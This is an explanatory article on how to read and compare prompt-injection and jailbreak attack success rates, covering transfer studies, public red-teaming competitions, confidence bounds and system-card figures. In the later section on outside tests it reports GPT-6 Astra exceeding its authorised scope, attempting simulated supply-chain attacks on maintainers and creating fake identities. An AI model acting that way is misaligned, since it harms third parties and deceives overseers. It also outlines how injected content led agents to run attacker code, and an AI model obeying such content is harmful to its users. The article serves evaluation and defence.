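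Adversarially trained classifiers share some weaknesses, but most attacks on one fail on the others. Among the four that Wang and colleagues tested, transfer rates ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%, or about 10% to 32% after normalisation. These rates are well above the near-zero transfer from ordinary networks to robust ones. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks could change these results, but their data can't show whether they would.

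### When white-box and transfer results disagree

Suppose that two targets have these results, with invented numbers and the same surrogate and budget for both.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| White-box ASR | 90% | 50% |
| Transfer ASR | 20% | 35% |
| Normalised transfer rate | 22% | 70% |

B is safer against an attacker who has the weights, but A is safer against one who has only the surrogate. The white-box row therefore matters most for an open-weight model. The transfer row matters more for a model that stays on a company's servers, provided that attackers couldn't find a better surrogate. The normalised rate shows only that A depends heavily on keeping its weights secret and B doesn't, not which model is safer.

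If the weights might leak, the developer can compare the expected ASR of A and B. If the attacker has the weights with probability $q$, A's expected ASR is $20+70q$ per cent and B's is $35+15q$ per cent. A is better when $q$ is below about 27%, and B is better above that.

Many attackers fall between these two cases because they can query the target. Suya and colleagues first tried attacks built on four surrogates, then used Square, a query-based attack, on the images where the transferred attacks had failed. The combination fooled the target every time with an average of 117 queries per image, compared with 2,317 for Square alone. A developer who measures transfer and queries separately would overestimate how many queries such an attacker needs. The transfer rate may also be much lower than an adaptive attacker's success rate.

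### The dispute over language models

Papers on language models make conflicting claims about transfer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which introduced GCG, reported that strings built on small open models also worked on commercial ones. Its best results included success rates of 66% on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% on Claude 2. A request counted as a success if any of several strings worked, so these rates are closer to an ASR at $k$ than to the transfer rate of a single attack.

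In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tried to reproduce this kind of transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent. This was partly because models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran directly on them.

The two findings are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed that some strings work on some models that weren't used to create them, and Meade and colleagues showed that an attacker can't rely on this with a new target. "Transferable" can describe both a 2% rate and a 66% rate, so the disagreement is partly about how often an attack must work on other models to be called transferable.

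Image attacks transferred even less. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues built image jailbreaks using more than 40 open models that read both pictures and text. The images worked on the models they were built on, but almost never on others. They transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model from different stages of training.

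Later studies found more transfer, but their attacks had different goals. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that altered images could make leading commercial models misread what a picture shows. Wang and colleagues' attacks on systems that answer questions about pictures likewise aimed only to cause a wrong answer. An attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture probably transfers more easily than one that overrides its safety training, much as untargeted attacks on classifiers transfer more easily than targeted ones. Neither study therefore overturns Schaeffer's result about jailbreaks.

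### A public prompt-injection competition

Attacks written by people seem to transfer between models more readily than attacks found by gradient search. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it.

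The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus is much higher when counted by scenario, since participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. Participants saw the full conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers often wouldn't.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each one once on nearly every model, leaving out some attacks for the few models that couldn't process images. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Opus to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on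 Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. That may be right, but there were only 44 such attacks, and participants could reuse attacks that had already worked on other models. If some of the 44 were reused, they transferred widely partly because they had been selected for working on other models. The "source" in these results is the model on which an attack succeeded, which may not be the one on which a participant developed it.

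Choosing attacks because they succeeded biases transfer rates in several ways, the most basic of which comes from chance. Suppose every attack has a 30% chance of working on each of two models, and an evaluator keeps those that worked once on the first model. About 30% of these will work on the second. The other 70% appear to have failed to transfer, but about 70% would also fail if they were run again on the first model. A fair comparison therefore uses the success rate from a fresh run on the first model. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks in this way, and those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

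The selection of attacks also makes models that contributed few or none of them look more robust by comparison. Opus's 2.5% success rate amounts to about 67 successes. At least 22 of these must be repeat successes from the 44 attacks Opus contributed, so without them its rate would be 1.7% or less.

The same problem affects comparisons between old and new models. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition and so contributed no attacks, had a rate of 16%, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bias can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed at most 369 attacks, and even if all of them worked again, about 36% of the remaining attacks must have succeeded too. But the test doesn't measure how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist people trying to break it.

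The measured rates also depend on which models the attacks came from. Most came from the less robust models, because few attacks had succeeded against the robust ones. Giving each source model equal weight would raise Opus's rate, since the attacks that work best on it would count for more.

Dziemian and colleagues also report "universal" attacks, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This doesn't mean that any single attack worked in all 21 scenarios. The 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of those scenarios and models. The group is still good evidence that one idea can work widely with small changes. But an evaluator who counts its members as 63 separate attacks gives one participant's idea more weight than all 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus.

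## Comparing two systems and reading a published comparison

A fair comparison should be designed around the decision it will inform. For example, suppose a shop is choosing between two agents to read customers' emails and issue refunds. The attacker is anyone who can send an email, and might get 20 tries before the shop blocks them. The shop could lose money to wrongful refunds and leak customer data. It would learn almost nothing about this risk from a published ASR for jailbreaks of a chat model, so it needs to run its own test and should settle the conditions beforehand.

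| What to fix | In the shop's case |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, instructions, filters and permissions that the agent would have in use |
| Goals | 200 harmful outcomes, in roughly the proportions that the shop expects attackers to want |
| Access | One email per attempt, with no view of the agent's instructions or reasoning |
| Effort | The same attackers, working hours and computing budget for each agent |
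| Attempts | Results at 1 and at 20 |
| Judge | Code that checks the refund records, and people who check possible leaks |

Attackers should pursue the same goals against both agents, but they need not send the same emails. Taking emails developed against one agent and replaying them on the other would measure transfer, so the attackers need an equal chance to adapt to each. The shop should also test both agents over the same few days, because a provider may update a model without notice. Each agent should also do a batch of ordinary refund work with and without attacks, and the shop should report the share completed beside the ASR.

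If agent B then has the lower ASR, we know only that it did better on this test. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that calling B safer takes two further steps. We have to infer, perhaps with the help of statistics, that B would also do better on other goals and attacks of the same kind. We also have to judge that this difference is what "safer" should mean, which statistics can't settle.

### What a result of zero can show

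Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, in 129 simulated web environments containing prompt injections from professional red-teamers. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, the agent always saw the injected text, and code checked whether the attack had worked. With a set of safeguards called auto mode switched on, no attack succeeded.

Let $p$ be the true share of such environments in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. The chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent environments is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

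$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n=129$ the bound is 2.3%. A system that fails in 2% of environments would get a perfect score about 7% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence against a failure rate of 10% but weak evidence against a rate of 2%. Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, failed in one of the 129 environments with auto mode on, and this test can't distinguish it from the newer model.

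The zero is also a result for Opus 5 and auto mode combined. Auto mode scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attackers beat Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 environments, or 8.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the zero in its opening paragraph and explains further down that the result depends on auto mode. For a company that builds its own agent on the model alone, 8.5% is the relevant figure.

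Small differences between low rates take many trials to establish. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent trials. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 trials per system. Telling 2% from 20% takes only about 45, though the formula is rough for numbers that small.

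### Why repeated attempts are not independent trials

Attacking 114 scenarios ten times each produces 1,140 attempts, but they aren't independent trials. Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together because they share a task, tools and an injection point.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on computer use, in which the agent works a screen with a mouse and keyboard. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.8% for the success rate. But another set of 14 scenarios might easily have included no vulnerable scenarios, or two. Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a success rate of one in 14, with an interval from 0.2% to 34%.

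A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the attempts are worth. With $m$ attempts at each of $n$ scenarios, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 1,290 attempts in the browser test would be worth about 235. Clustering in that test was certainly strong. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and independent successes at that rate would have reached about 40 environments instead of 11.

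An evaluator with the full results can use the bootstrap instead of estimating $\rho$. A program draws 129 environments at random from the original 129, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ASR using all the attempts in each. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting ASRs as the interval. This doesn't work when no attack succeeded, because every draw would also give zero, so the bound above is better in that case.

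Clustering also affects which model looks better. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards, with 0.93% of attempts succeeding against 3.70%. But attackers beat Sonnet 5 in nine environments and Opus 5 in 11, which is no real difference. An attack that worked on Opus 5 tended to keep working, while one that worked on Sonnet 5 usually worked only once. Sonnet 5 is therefore better at resisting an attacker who has one attempt, but the two models are about equal when the attacker has ten.

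Attacks can be near-copies of each other too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attackers on 560 practice tasks. One collected 7,132 successful injections and the other 4,282, but both kept reusing a few tricks in new wording. When the team retrained a small model on each collection, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of four setups. A vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many different techniques those attacks used.

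### Comparing two systems goal by goal

In one of those setups, the team tested both retrained models on the same 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. Using the attack that worked best against each model, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other in 11, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the two results had come from separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1 to 41 points, so chance could explain the whole gap.

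Because the tasks are the same, a paired comparison is possible, which looks at the tasks where the two models differ. Let $b$ be the number of tasks on which only the first model fails, $c$ the number on which only the second fails, and $n$ the number of tasks. The difference in ASR and its standard error are

$$\hat d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% interval is about $\hat d\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. The published totals show that $b-c$ is 8 but don't give $b$ and $c$ separately. The table shows two possible pairs of values.

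| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as by chance | 5 | 14 | 6 | −1 to 41 points |
| As much as possible | 11 | 8 | 0 | 8 to 32 points |

Pairing does not help in the top row. In the bottom row, the first model failed every task that the second failed, so the difficulty of the tasks cancels out and the difference is clear. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a $p$-value of 0.12 for the top row and 0.008 for the bottom one. A published comparison should therefore give these four counts or, better, the result for every goal. The same method works with several attempts per goal if each goal counts once, as achieved or not achieved within the limit.

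Even a clear paired result would apply only to these two trained models. Retraining with a different random starting point might change the gap, so the same pattern in three of four setups is stronger evidence here than a narrow interval in one.

### Attacks that nobody tried

A confidence interval describes how much the result might change with new scenarios and attempts drawn in the same way. It doesn't account for kinds of attack that the test left out.

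*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an ASR of 0.00%. Treating all 720 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.4%, while counting only the 72 scenarios gives 4.1%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then built an attack that made the agent run the attacker's code through its ordinary steps in handling a file, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. The attack worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of tries.

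Both results can be correct. The 0.00% is an average over 72 scenarios that the firm chose, while Rehberger's figure is for one attack that he had refined until it worked. Neither figure estimates the share of real attacks that would succeed. The 4.1% bound didn't apply to his attack, because the attack didn't come from the population that the firm had sampled. More runs of the 72 scenarios would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to his result.

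### Reading the Claude Opus 5 benchmark

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also compares it with other companies' models on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) within one attempt and within 15 attempts where the card's text states it.

| Model | Developer | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
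| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | | 43.9% |

Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It replaces Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Claude models had scored so well on that benchmark for several releases that it no longer distinguished between them. Competitors searched for attacks on frontier models in 28 new scenarios, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The harmful outcomes include stolen data, destroyed data and unintended payments. The builders then removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models.

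Nobody rewrote these attacks for Opus 5, so the figures are static ASRs. Keeping only attacks that transfer widely also excludes those that exploit a weakness specific to one model. According to the card, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because that model was a target in the competition, which biases the result against it.

Developers may also have trained on related attacks. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the earlier competition that this benchmark builds on, gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Sharing attacks is a sensible way to improve defences, but a later model's low ASR may partly reflect familiarity with this style of attack. They also removed duplicates only when the text was identical, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successful attacks. If the new benchmark was built in the same way, its 1,130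 attacks contain far fewer distinct ideas.

The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is less certain than it looks. The 3.5-point difference at 15 attempts is an average over 28 scenarios, so it is equivalent to one scenario. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, success rates of 0.2% and 0.5% correspond to about two successful attacks and five or six. Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests all favour Opus 5 too, and that agreement is better evidence of improvement than this benchmark alone.

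The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol equals about five scenarios. A single attempt on Sol also succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so this difference can only have put Claude at a disadvantage. The evidence that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better than Sol is therefore fairly strong, but a ratio of "ten times" is much less reliable because the 2.0% is based on so few successes.

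The comparison lacks a usefulness score from the same 28 scenarios. In a separate test, Opus 5 carried out 99.82% of legitimate security requests, so its low ASR doesn't seem to come from refusing work in general. But that test contained no injections, so it didn't measure whether Opus 5 abandons the user's task when it sees suspicious text.

### One model in several settings

The same system card shows how much a model's apparent safety depends on where the agent works. All figures below are with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

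| Setting | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Browser, per attempt | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 is close to Opus 5 in the top three rows, but in the browser row it is close to the much weaker Opus 4.8. A company deploying a browser agent could choose the wrong model if it relied on any of the other three rows. The attacker also differs between rows. For coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained on earlier models and then reused its attacks on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, the coding row exaggerates the improvement since then.

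Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an even wider spread. According to VentureBeat, its system card reports an ASR of 0% in coding after 200 attempts without safeguards. On a graphical interface with extended thinking, the ASR without safeguards was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. Safeguards reduced the ASR at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

VentureBeat describes this as moving the "same attack" to another environment. In the Opus 5 card, the coding and computer-use tests use different scenarios and differently trained attackers, so if the earlier card used a similar design, the difference in results isn't due to the interface alone. The figures at 200 attempts also match 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and eight of 14 with them, and the later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had 14 too, the safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by three,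 which is too few to say how much they help. But 11 successes in 14 are enough to show that Opus 4.6 without safeguards was unsafe in this setting against a persistent attacker, whatever its score in coding.

Figures from successive cards also don't establish a trend. The attack success rate in coding was 0% for Opus 4.6 and 7.03% per attempt for Opus 4.8 three months later, but a stronger attacker could account for some or all of the rise. Even figures for the same model differ between cards. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8's own card gave it a browser attack success rate of 0.5% with safeguards, and the Opus 5 card gives it 0.08% with auto mode. Anthropic also revised the Opus 4.6 card after publication, on at least three dates in February 2026, so a quoted figure needs the date of the card version it came from.

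### Checking one developer's figures against another's

Until recently, developers' figures were hardly comparable. VentureBeat set Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser beside OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's figure is an ASR against attackers who adapt, while OpenAI's is the share of attacks the model resisted when tested with known attacks on one kind of tool. Google published no number for its Gemini 3 models. A developer that tests rigorously and publishes everything can easily look worst in such a comparison.

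OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now also reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an ASR within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in two quarters, while Anthropic used 1,130 from one quarter. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on and says its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

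Astra's 8.5% is therefore not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Scaling it by the ratio of Sol's two results gives $8.5\times20.0/27.0\approx6.3\%$, which would still be worse than Opus 5's result. But this assumes that the change of attacks affected both OpenAI models in the same proportion, and nobody has checked that. According to the cards, Astra and Opus 5 are both much harder to attack than Sol.

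OpenAI's internal tests rank its models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives these average ASRs for injections hidden in outside material.

| Model | OpenAI's internal test, per attempt | IPI benchmark in Anthropic's card, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
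| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The number of attempts and the type of attack could each explain part of the reversal. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker also used in OpenAI's training. A model may learn to resist GPT-Red in particular, which could easily account for the internal differences of less than a percentage point. The Gray Swan ranking is more convincing for choosing among the three, because its gaps are larger and its attacks came from people outside OpenAI. The internal test also found a further fall, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, and the outside benchmark shows a change in the same direction.

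In late 2026, Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports its own tests of many developers' models on 17 benchmarks. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models did best on prompt injection. Gemini 4 Argon had an ASR of 2.3% within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon had 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

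These results support Anthropic's claim that its models are among the most resistant, but they no longer support the claim that its models lead. The order of the top few models means little, because it takes many trials to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 4%. The gap between the top few and the two weakest models is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it isn't a disinterested party. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its clients, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The prompt-injection results don't obviously favour OpenAI, or Nvidia, which helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks. But most of the public evidence on prompt injection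 in frontier models now depends on attacks collected by one company, so any gap in its competitions will affect everyone's figures.

Outside tests can also qualify a developer's claim that its agent stays within its authorised scope when nobody is attacking it. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket adds that the announcement left out less favourable independent findings. In independent evaluations described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities.

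These findings show that a single 0% result establishes little, though they don't show that Astra is worse than Sol. OpenAI cautions in its system card that a zero in a narrow test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. The announcement included neither this caution nor the less favourable results.

### When the lower ASR means the larger loss

An ASR counts a nuisance email and an emptied bank account equally. To take account of severity, let $s_h$ be the share of attacks that aim at harm $h$, $r_h$ the success rate for that harm and $w_h$ the loss from one success. The expected loss per attack is

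$$\sum_h s_h\,r_h\,w_h.$$

The table compares two agents, with invented numbers.

| Attacker's goal | Share of attacks | Loss per success | ASR on A | ASR on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a nuisance email | 80% | $10 | 10% | 3% |
| Leak a customer's record | 15% | $1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Make a large payment | 5% | $20,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| All attacks | 100% | | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Expected loss per attack | | | $5.80 | $23.24 |

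Agent B's attack success rate is a third of A's, but B loses its owner four times as much money. Nearly all of that loss comes from attacks involving large payments, which make up one attack in 20. The owner can choose between the agents without knowing exactly how much a large payment would cost, since A is better whenever it costs more than about $620.

The expected loss depends heavily on the harm that is hardest to measure. Showing that A's rate for large payments is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 independent trials with no successful attacks. An evaluator should therefore give severe goals a larger share of the test than they have in real attacks, then use the real shares in the formula. If a harm is unacceptable at any frequency, the evaluator should report its rate separately, with its own limit, because an average could hide it.

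OpenAI's card has a real example, again from tests without an attacker, in which agents did ambiguous office tasks. Without an added policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower overall rate of harmful outcomes than GPT-5.6 Luna (18.8% against 19.7%) and leaked data slightly less often (14.1% against 15.4%). But Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 33.5% for Luna. On these figures, a firm whose agent can spend money has reason to prefer Luna, despite Sol's lower overall rate. With the confirmation policy, which users get by default, the transaction rate fell to 7.4% for Sol and 5.3% for Luna, so adding the policy reduced unauthorised transactions far more than choosing Luna over Sol would.

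### Questions to ask about a reported rate

1. What does the percentage count: attempts, goals or scenarios, and how many of each were there?
2. Which version of the model was it, with which instructions and safeguards, and will your product have the same ones?
3. What could the attacker see and change, and how many attempts did they get?
4. Who made the attacks, on which models, and did anyone adapt them to this system?
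5. Could the developer have trained on these attacks or similar ones?
6. Who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and did people check those decisions?
7. How much ordinary work did the system complete in the same test?
8. How wide is the interval when each scenario counts once, and did both systems face the same scenarios?
9. Which harms make up the successes, and how much would each one cost you?
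10. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who decided which results to publish?
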